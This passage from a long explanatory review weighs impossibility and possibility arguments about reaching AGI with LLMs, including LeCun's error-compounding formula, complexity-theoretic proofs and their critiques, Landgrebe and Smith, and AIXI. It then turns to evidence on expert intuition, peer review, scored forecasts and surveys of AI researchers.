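| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the error rate stays constant throughout the answer, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

Even if all these premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times as long, so the formula implies a limit on task length only if something stops the error rate from falling, which LeCun would need to argue separately.

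The premise that errors are uncorrectable is the least realistic. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time instead of almost never. Reasoning models often abandon a line of argument and start again. If one of them writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer 90% of the time, LeCun's formula would require it to make a fatal error only about once in 190,000 tokens. It more likely makes many errors and recovers from most of them.

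Sinha and colleagues tested the other premises in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure only whether models can carry out a long procedure, they supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At every turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Large models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on the first turn.

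However, the error rate per step rose as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when the conversation already contained errors of their own. The researchers confirmed this by planting wrong totals in the history. Ordinary LLMs therefore did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, since it assumes a constant error rate. Making the models larger did not fix the problem, but training them to reason before answering largely did, without the kind of redesign LeCun had in mind. GPT-5 executed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

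Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found better support for the formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which reanalysed METR's early time-horizon data. The data fitted fairly well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it completes half of one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Tasks it can complete 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and tasks it can complete 99% of the time about a seventieth as long. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He also noted that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would imply, perhaps because people are better at correcting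 earlier mistakes.

Ord's finding supports the shape of LeCun's curve for the agents of that period but not the conclusion that LLMs are doomed, because the half-life kept growing from one model to the next. The shape may also no longer hold. With a constant risk of failure, a model's 80% horizon would be a third of its 50% horizon. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 puts it at a tenth, which means the model's success rate falls more gradually on long tasks.

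The argument also applies to LeCun's own proposal. A world model that predicts ten steps ahead bases each prediction on the previous one, so its errors can build up too. LeCun can answer that his system would predict in abstract terms, which need fewer steps, and would plan again after seeing what happened. Those are good answers, but an LLM agent can also make a rough plan and revise it after running a test.

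### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went much further than LeCun. They claimed a formal proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by learning from data, whatever the method. "Feasibly" has a technical meaning here. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n³. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2^n needs about 10³⁰.

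Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free, unbiased examples of situations paired with human behaviour. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves as people do and fits in her computer's memory is guaranteed to exist. She only has to find a program that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance, and her method is allowed to fail much of the time. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they reason that if it is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, real engineers must face a harder one.

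The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given a standard assumption about computation.
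3. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
4. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. The fast method therefore cannot exist.

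Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as the capacity for language. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human until they are rigorously tested.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in one such proof, at the step where it gives examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem to Dr. Ingenia's method for learning human behaviour. The symbol D first denotes the distribution of human behaviour in different situations, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary strings of bits, so its failure on them would not show that it cannot learn human behaviour. The proof works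 only if the method can learn from every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, which is much harder than learning from people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. The proof covers this kind of data and, at the other extreme, distributions whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function. Of the two, only the hash function makes the problem hard, because it scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn the pattern from examples.

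Guerzhoy also offers a test of the proof that requires no complexity theory, which is to replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", the image collection used in the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although computers have been doing it for years. It would even show that learning to tell whether an image is brighter than a medium grey is intractable.

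Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than the real one in some ways (perfect data, a low standard of success) and harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. A defender could argue that the generous conditions make the result a lower limit on the real difficulty, but nobody has shown that Dr. Ingenia's problem is no harder overall than the real one, as this argument requires.

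Another defence is that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts because people can follow any algorithm, including an encryption scheme. Guerzhoy accepts that no system could predict what somebody will write when encrypting a message with a secret random key. But this failure is uninteresting, because another person could not predict it either. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down when they follow an algorithm.

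The low standard of success creates another problem for the proof's conclusion. Choosing the next word of a sentence is human behaviour, and LLMs predict it far better than chance. After training, their uncertainty is roughly that of choosing among seven equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at any particular size does not contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that systems of the size people will build in the next few decades must fail.

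In his later paper, Guerzhoy also challenges the assumption behind Hirahara's result. Such proofs depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy argues that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human-level language, so if no physical process can do this tractably, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his objection about the data. Tractability describes how the resources needed grow with size, and a single species with brains of one size is little evidence about that growth. The proof also covers only learning from recorded examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

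None of this proves that AGI by learning is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Their theorem is a good argument against the view that a general-purpose learner with enough data can learn anything. But supporters of LLMs need to claim only that language and the other things people do have enough structure for a particular kind of network to learn them.

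### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

The most recent impossibility argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible and restated their case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that no adequate model of human intelligence can be obtained because people and their surroundings are complex systems. Such systems constantly exchange energy with their environment, depend on context and keep developing new kinds of behaviour. The argument does not depend on how long a computation takes.

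The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith give a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, in every round. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, but the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

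They apply this to machine learning as follows. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of past cases. The usual guarantee that it will make few errors on future cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution. In a non-ergodic world the distribution keeps changing, so the guarantee fails. They conclude that nobody can take an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces, so no trained system can reproduce it.

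Some arguments that an approach cannot work move from "there is no guarantee" to "it is impossible". A theorem that guarantees success under certain conditions doesn't imply failure when those conditions are missing. For example, someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no statistical guarantee of coping with traffic in Rome, but may still cope.

The gamble is also non-ergodic, but it is very easy to model. A short program can calculate both averages and work out how much to stake. If the gambler stakes only a quarter of her money in each round, her wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then their conclusion that modelling is impossible rests on their claim about complexity rather than on non-ergodicity. They have no comparable theorem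 for that claim.

The best answer to Landgrebe and Smith uses their own views. They are materialists, and they say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. It does so without a complete mathematical model of its environment, so acting intelligently in an unpredictable world does not require one. Building an AGI would not require a complete model of the brain either, any more than designing an aircraft requires a complete model of a pigeon. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no process of design or training can produce another kind of system with this ability, but their premises concern only how well mathematics can describe the brain.

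They could reply that engineers, unlike evolution, have to work through software, which can only contain models somebody was able to obtain. But training often produces abilities that nobody could have specified in advance. They already accept that LLMs are computable partial models and are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully. The dispute is then about how far partial models can go, which is an empirical question.

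Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long document given to an LLM is a new sequence. They may mean situations of a new kind. GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 count against that version too, though Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a game with fixed rules isn't the open world they have in mind. Their evidence from benchmarks is partly out of date, since they cite the low scores on SWE-Bench Pro at its release but not the large rise that followed. They also concede that defective benchmarks cannot prove their thesis.

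### Proofs that AGI is possible

Others argue that a computer can do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith set out a careful version of this argument, based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. They object that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure.

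The objection about measurement is decisive against simulating a particular brain particle by particle. It matters much less for the claim that AGI is possible in principle, because that claim doesn't depend on copying a particular person. A materialist can also reject the step about simulation. Roger Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain uses physical processes no ordinary computer can reproduce. Few scientists agree with him, but his position shows that the premise that brains are physical isn't enough by itself to establish that AGI is possible in principle.

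Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only that some arrangement of matter, and probably some program, has general intelligence. It doesn't establish whether that program resembles an LLM, a world model or a set of logical rules, or how much finding it would cost. The only approach it directly supports is brain emulation, which nobody can yet carry out.

Supporters of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. These theorems show that a network with a single middle layer and enough units can match any continuous function as closely as one likes, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. However, Landgrebe and Smith point out that this result does not establish whether training on a finite amount of data would ever find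 the right weights. Polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x − 1, have the same approximation property, and nobody expects to reach AGI by fitting bigger polynomials.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is a more ambitious attempt. It is a complete mathematical description of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. At each step, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be generating what it observes.
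2. It discards those that conflict with anything it has observed so far.
3. It gives each remaining program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so that shorter programs count for more.
4. It works out which plan would earn the highest weighted average reward across those programs, and takes the first action in that plan.

Suppose AIXI has observed the sequence 1, 1, 1. A 10-bit program that always prints 1 and a 20-bit program that prints three 1s followed by 0s both fit the sequence. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so based on these two programs, AIXI gives a much higher probability to another 1 than to a 0. If a 0 appears, AIXI rules out the shorter program.

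By construction, AIXI achieves the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, provided that both use the same reference machine. But nobody can build it, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing the next observation, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits with a running time of up to t. The computation it needs at each step grows roughly as t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, 2^l is around 10³⁰¹, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

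In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a small family of statistical models, and exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. Their program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience. It succeeded because of the choice of models and the sampling method, neither of which is covered by AIXI's optimality theorem. An LLM also predicts what comes next from what came before, so one could call it a rough approximation of the predictive half of AIXI. One could say the same of many of its rivals, so AIXI gives no reason to prefer any of them.

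### Questions to ask about a proof

Novices who cannot check a proof's mathematics can still ask several useful questions about it, and experts can use the same questions to find its premise.

- What kind of limit does the argument claim? Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by whether they claim that no computer can do the task, that doing it would take too long, that the model's design cannot represent the solution, that the model cannot learn the solution from a feasible amount of data, or that the task isn't computation at all. He finds that many arguments which sound like the stronger claims are really about learning. LeCun's argument about world models is one. A large enough network can represent a world model, so the issue is whether training will produce one, which no existing theorem settles.
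- Would the same proof rule out something that already exists? One can substitute a solved task, as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet, or a human being. People also make errors at every step of a long job, and they finish some long jobs.
- Does the limit apply at the sizes people will actually use? A result about what happens as n grows without end may have no consequences for a machine built in 2030.
- Does it still apply if the system can check its work, use tools or add another layer? If not, it limits one design, and its author should say so.
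- Would a proof of possibility work equally well for an approach that nobody believes in? If it would, it cannot be a reason to fund a particular one.
- What result would its author accept as evidence against the premise?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They also reported that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. Within months, GPT-3 could do such sums. Guerzhoy treats this as a possible refutation of a claim about what models can learn from text. It doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller could hold that a model gets every sum right without understanding any of them. But anyone who defends the claim about meaning this way can no longer use it to predict what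 language models will be unable to do.

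## How accurately experts foresee which methods will succeed

When proofs and trends don't settle a question, researchers rely on judgement built up over years of work. An experienced researcher may feel sure that an approach won't work without being able to say why, and may be right. Psychologists have studied when such intuitions are reliable, and several experiments have tested the judgement of AI researchers directly.

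### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein documented its successes. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. The evidence on Klein's side included nurses who noticed infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them, although at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could tell how each would perform, and he still felt this after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

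They explain both cases by treating intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and memory supplies the answer. This works only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues. It need not be certain. Poker qualifies, because good bets pay off over many hands, but the future price of a single share does not.
2. The expert has had enough practice to learn the cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

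An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. It depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so repetitive weak evidence can make someone very sure. Skill in one task also may not extend to another. Auditors, for example, are good at checking unpaid invoices but worse at spotting fraud.

Small AI experiments partly meet the conditions. A researcher who changes a training method usually gets a score within hours or weeks, and may do this hundreds of times in a career. But the cues are less reliable than in firefighting, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The feedback is also less clear than it looks, because a programming mistake can make a good idea fail. And researchers seldom find out whether the ideas they rejected would have worked.

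This last problem can make experience misleading. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Similarly, a laboratory head who refuses computing time to an approach he considers hopeless can make his own prediction come true.

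Claims about AGI meet neither condition. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody has had feedback on which approaches lead to it. The closest substitute is watching a whole research programme, such as hand-written rules or neural networks, rise or fall, and a researcher sees only a few of those in a career. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared the task of predicting when AGI will arrive with a list of features that help or hinder expert judgement. The only feature they found that clearly helped was that people expect forecasters to make some mistakes.

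Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning progress through a lot of work and money, from insight. People estimate grind fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting when an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, will arrive. The claim that LLMs can reach AGI as they stand implies that only grind remains, but a forecaster first has to show that no insight is missing. Hassabis's forecast includes one or two breakthroughs, and he has no obvious way to predict when they will arrive.

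All of this concerns intuitive forecasts, so it doesn't discredit forecasts that come from an explicit model, such as the scaling formula behind Chinchilla. But that formula's success is only weak evidence that the researchers who used it could judge an unfamiliar design by reading about it.

### Guessing which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested that kind of judgement on pairs of ideas whose results were already known. Each pair came from a conference paper that reported results for both ideas on at least three benchmarks. One pair, for example, might be two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to do things its developers have forbidden). Judges read a description of each idea, without the results, and predicted which one had done better on more benchmarks.

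Twenty-five researchers in language processing served as the human judges, five for each of five topics. They had written 19 papers each on average, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging. All five researchers on a topic judged each of its pairs, spending about nine minutes apiece, so each of the 45 pairs received about 45 minutes of expert attention. Wen and colleagues compared their judgments with those of a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for older papers.

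With 45 pairs, the uncertainty is large. The standard error of an accuracy p over n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for the experts' majority vote is √(0.489 × 0.511/45), or about 0.075, and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way.

| Judge | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 63% |
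| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | 46% to 74% |
| Trained model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

The accuracy of the majority vote was therefore indistinguishable from chance, though the experts' true accuracy on such pairs could be as high as 63%. The model's lead of seven pairs is also uncertain. If the model and the experts were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, a gap that large would appear about one time in seven.

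Wen and colleagues picked the best judge on each topic using the same answers that produced the 60.0%, so that figure is not evidence that a few experts have real foresight. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get 69% right on average. Identifying experts with real foresight would take a second round of questions.

On average, an expert's answer matched the majority answer for that pair 75.1% of the time. Experts who guessed at random would match it 69% of the time, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. The actual agreement was somewhat higher, by too much to be luck, so the experts did share some opinions about what makes an idea promising, but those opinions did not help them. They may have favoured mathematical ideas. When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, its complexity often misled them.

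The experts would probably have done better on ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a "challenging" subset, although the only selection they describe is by topic. The model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which suggests that the 45 were harder or that it was unlucky on them. It also got 63.6% right on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an established method. The model could not have already read those results, but 33 pairs are too few to rule out guessing.

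A trained model may have an advantage here for the reason Kahneman and Klein give for the success of simple statistical rules. When cues are weak, statistics can still detect a slight regularity, and a rule applies it the same way every time. In a review of 136 studies that compared such rules with professionals' judgements, mostly in medicine and psychology, the rules did better in 63 and the professionals in eight, with no clear difference in the rest. If this also explains the model's result, descriptions of research ideas contain some information about which will work, but the cues are too weak for people to learn reliably from experience.

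In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan followed this up in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on most of the pairs, got 77.1% of the 869 held-out pairs right. GPT-5, without such training, got 61.1%. Both models judged each pair twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong, so random guessing would score only 25%. Wen and colleagues used the same rule for their model but asked each person only once, so their comparison with human experts was, if anything, unfair to the model.

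On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, every model's accuracy fell below 50%. Mule and colleagues had no human judges, so nobody knows whether experts would have done better. The pairs from other fields also came from recent papers, whereas the main test used papers of all ages, some of which the models may have seen before, so part of the 77.1% could come from memory. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best of these small models scored 67.5%, about ten points less than the model trained for that test.

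These results bear only indirectly on AGI. Two methods in the same paper are usually close relatives with similar scores, while LLMs and hand-built architectures differ enormously, and big differences may be easier to foresee. Mule and colleagues' best small model got 71% of the closest pairs right and about 85% of the rest. But the people who judged small ideas knew exactly which benchmarks would be used and had seen hundreds of similar comparisons. Nobody judging routes to AGI has either advantage. There is little reason to trust an expert's unexplained feeling that an architecture will or won't scale to AGI when similar feelings do no better than chance on questions the expert has practised.

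### Judging research before and after it is finished

Experts also disagree about research that is already complete. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice measured this disagreement by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the first test, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran in 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

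Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the reason by splitting every reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality + leniency + opinion

- Quality is the part of the score that reviewers of the same paper share. Its variance, a measure of how much it differs from paper to paper, was 1.28.
- Leniency is how generous a reviewer is in general. Its variance was 0.24, and the organisers could correct for it.
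- Opinion is how far one reviewer's view of one paper departs from what the others think. Its variance was 1.27.

Once the organisers had removed leniency, opinion made up 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or half, of the variation in scores.

The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when the organisers repeated the test. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. Across all the pairs, one set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Authors also judged their own papers poorly. They typically gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance,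 when about 26% were accepted, and co-authors who ranked their joint papers contradicted each other about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence also tested whether reviewers' scores predicted how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers by 2021. The scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) and a weak but detectable one among rejected papers (0.22). Reviewers were apparently better at recognising poor papers than at picking out important ones. Even so, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

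Two facts limit what the missing correlation shows. The accepted papers had all scored well, and a correlation is hard to detect within such a narrow range of scores. Reviewers were also mainly judging quality, and a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may deserve a high score but receive few citations. Their answers to the review form's question about likely impact did predict citations slightly, with a correlation of 0.16. But they could see the finished results, which no one can do when judging an untested route to AGI.

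Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' ratings of research ideas change once the ideas have been carried out. In an earlier study, experts rated written ideas without knowing whether a person or an LLM had produced them, and preferred the LLM's. Si and his co-authors then paid 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each, which took about 100 hours per idea. A new group of experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

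| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, experts expected the LLM's ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the human ideas scored slightly higher, by a margin small enough to be chance. For individual ideas, the scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. Worse execution of the LLM's ideas doesn't seem to explain the change, since reviewers thought the researchers had implemented both kinds of idea equally faithfully and with equally good code.

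The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, so it is poor evidence about how good current models' ideas are. It is better evidence about the judges, who can miss weaknesses in a well-written idea that appear only when somebody tries it. LLMs have been tried on a huge scale and their weaknesses are public, while most rival approaches to AGI exist mainly as proposals and small demonstrations. This difference may explain some of the rivals' appeal. But the human ideas in the experiment kept most of their scores after they were tried, so an untried proposal will not necessarily disappoint.

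### Forecasts that people have scored

Forecasts with dates and probabilities allow a more direct test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) gave probabilities for future events. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The AI experts had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

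The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On this question, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters scored 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve. But the same people also underestimated scores on three benchmarks covering mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension. Over all four questions, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The rapid improvement of LLMs caused all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The experts did better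 than the superforecasters on each question, so knowing the field apparently helped.

Experts made the opposite mistake in a 2025 trial, overestimating how much AI tools would speed up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which METR studied 16 programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while specialists in machine learning predicted 38% and economists 39%.

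In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The forecasts had been reasonable, given that earlier studies of programmers at work had found gains in output of 14% to 51%. But even after the work, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They had used the tools for months without learning whether the tools saved time. Kahneman and Klein would expect this of people who get no clear feedback, and the programmers got none because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without.

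The slowdown may not have lasted. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, which could easily be chance. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks to avoid having to work without AI. The experts who overestimated the tools of early 2025 may therefore have made forecasts that were roughly right for the tools available a year later.

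The two errors are compatible because experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but overestimated how much a high-scoring system would help in a large, familiar project. Two episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that AI experts are always too optimistic or always too cautious.

### The misread spreadsheet column

The best-known claim about experts' foresight on AGI is Armstrong and Sotala's, that experts' dates for its arrival are no different from anybody else's. Their database held 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 indicated when machines would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The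 dates in 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to the dating of AI.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, showed that this comparison rested on a mistake. The spreadsheet did not record whether a person was an expert. It had several columns for the method behind a prediction, such as a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of them was headed "expert authority". This label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. It was attached to 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Sotala agreed that the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

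The mix-up put some people on both sides of the comparison. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and two others counted as experts when they only gave a date and as non-experts when they gave reasons. Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, was counted as a non-expert, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert. The comparison actually showed that predictions with stated reasons had much the same dates as predictions without.

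Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect success within 10 to 25 years, and about as optimistic as the futurists. People outside all three groups were the most doubtful. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

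Neither the corrected table nor the original comparison shows who was right, or whether experts know more than laymen. Laymen could have given similar dates by repeating what experts told them, and experts' dates may differ because they were optimistic before they became experts. Somebody who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this kind of selection could make a group's typical date about two decades too early. It put the effect of relying on people who volunteer predictions in public, instead of surveying a whole group, at less than a decade.

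A 1973 poll allows a partial check of experts' foresight. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 people working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf, reports that one person said 10 years, 16 said 20 years, 20 said 50 years and 26 said more than 50 years. As a group they were more cautious than people who had published predictions unprompted. The 17 who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong. The 20 who chose 50 years were predicting 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, so whether those 20 were right depends on how one defines AGI.

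## What experts disagree about, and what surveys of them show

Surveys since Michie's have reached thousands of researchers, and people often quote them to show what the field thinks of an approach. They are a useful check on the impression given by a few famous people. But respondents are usually self-selected, and a small change in a question can shift their forecasts by decades.

### Who said that scaling would not be enough

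The most quoted figure about the prospects of scaling comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The survey as a whole had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research.

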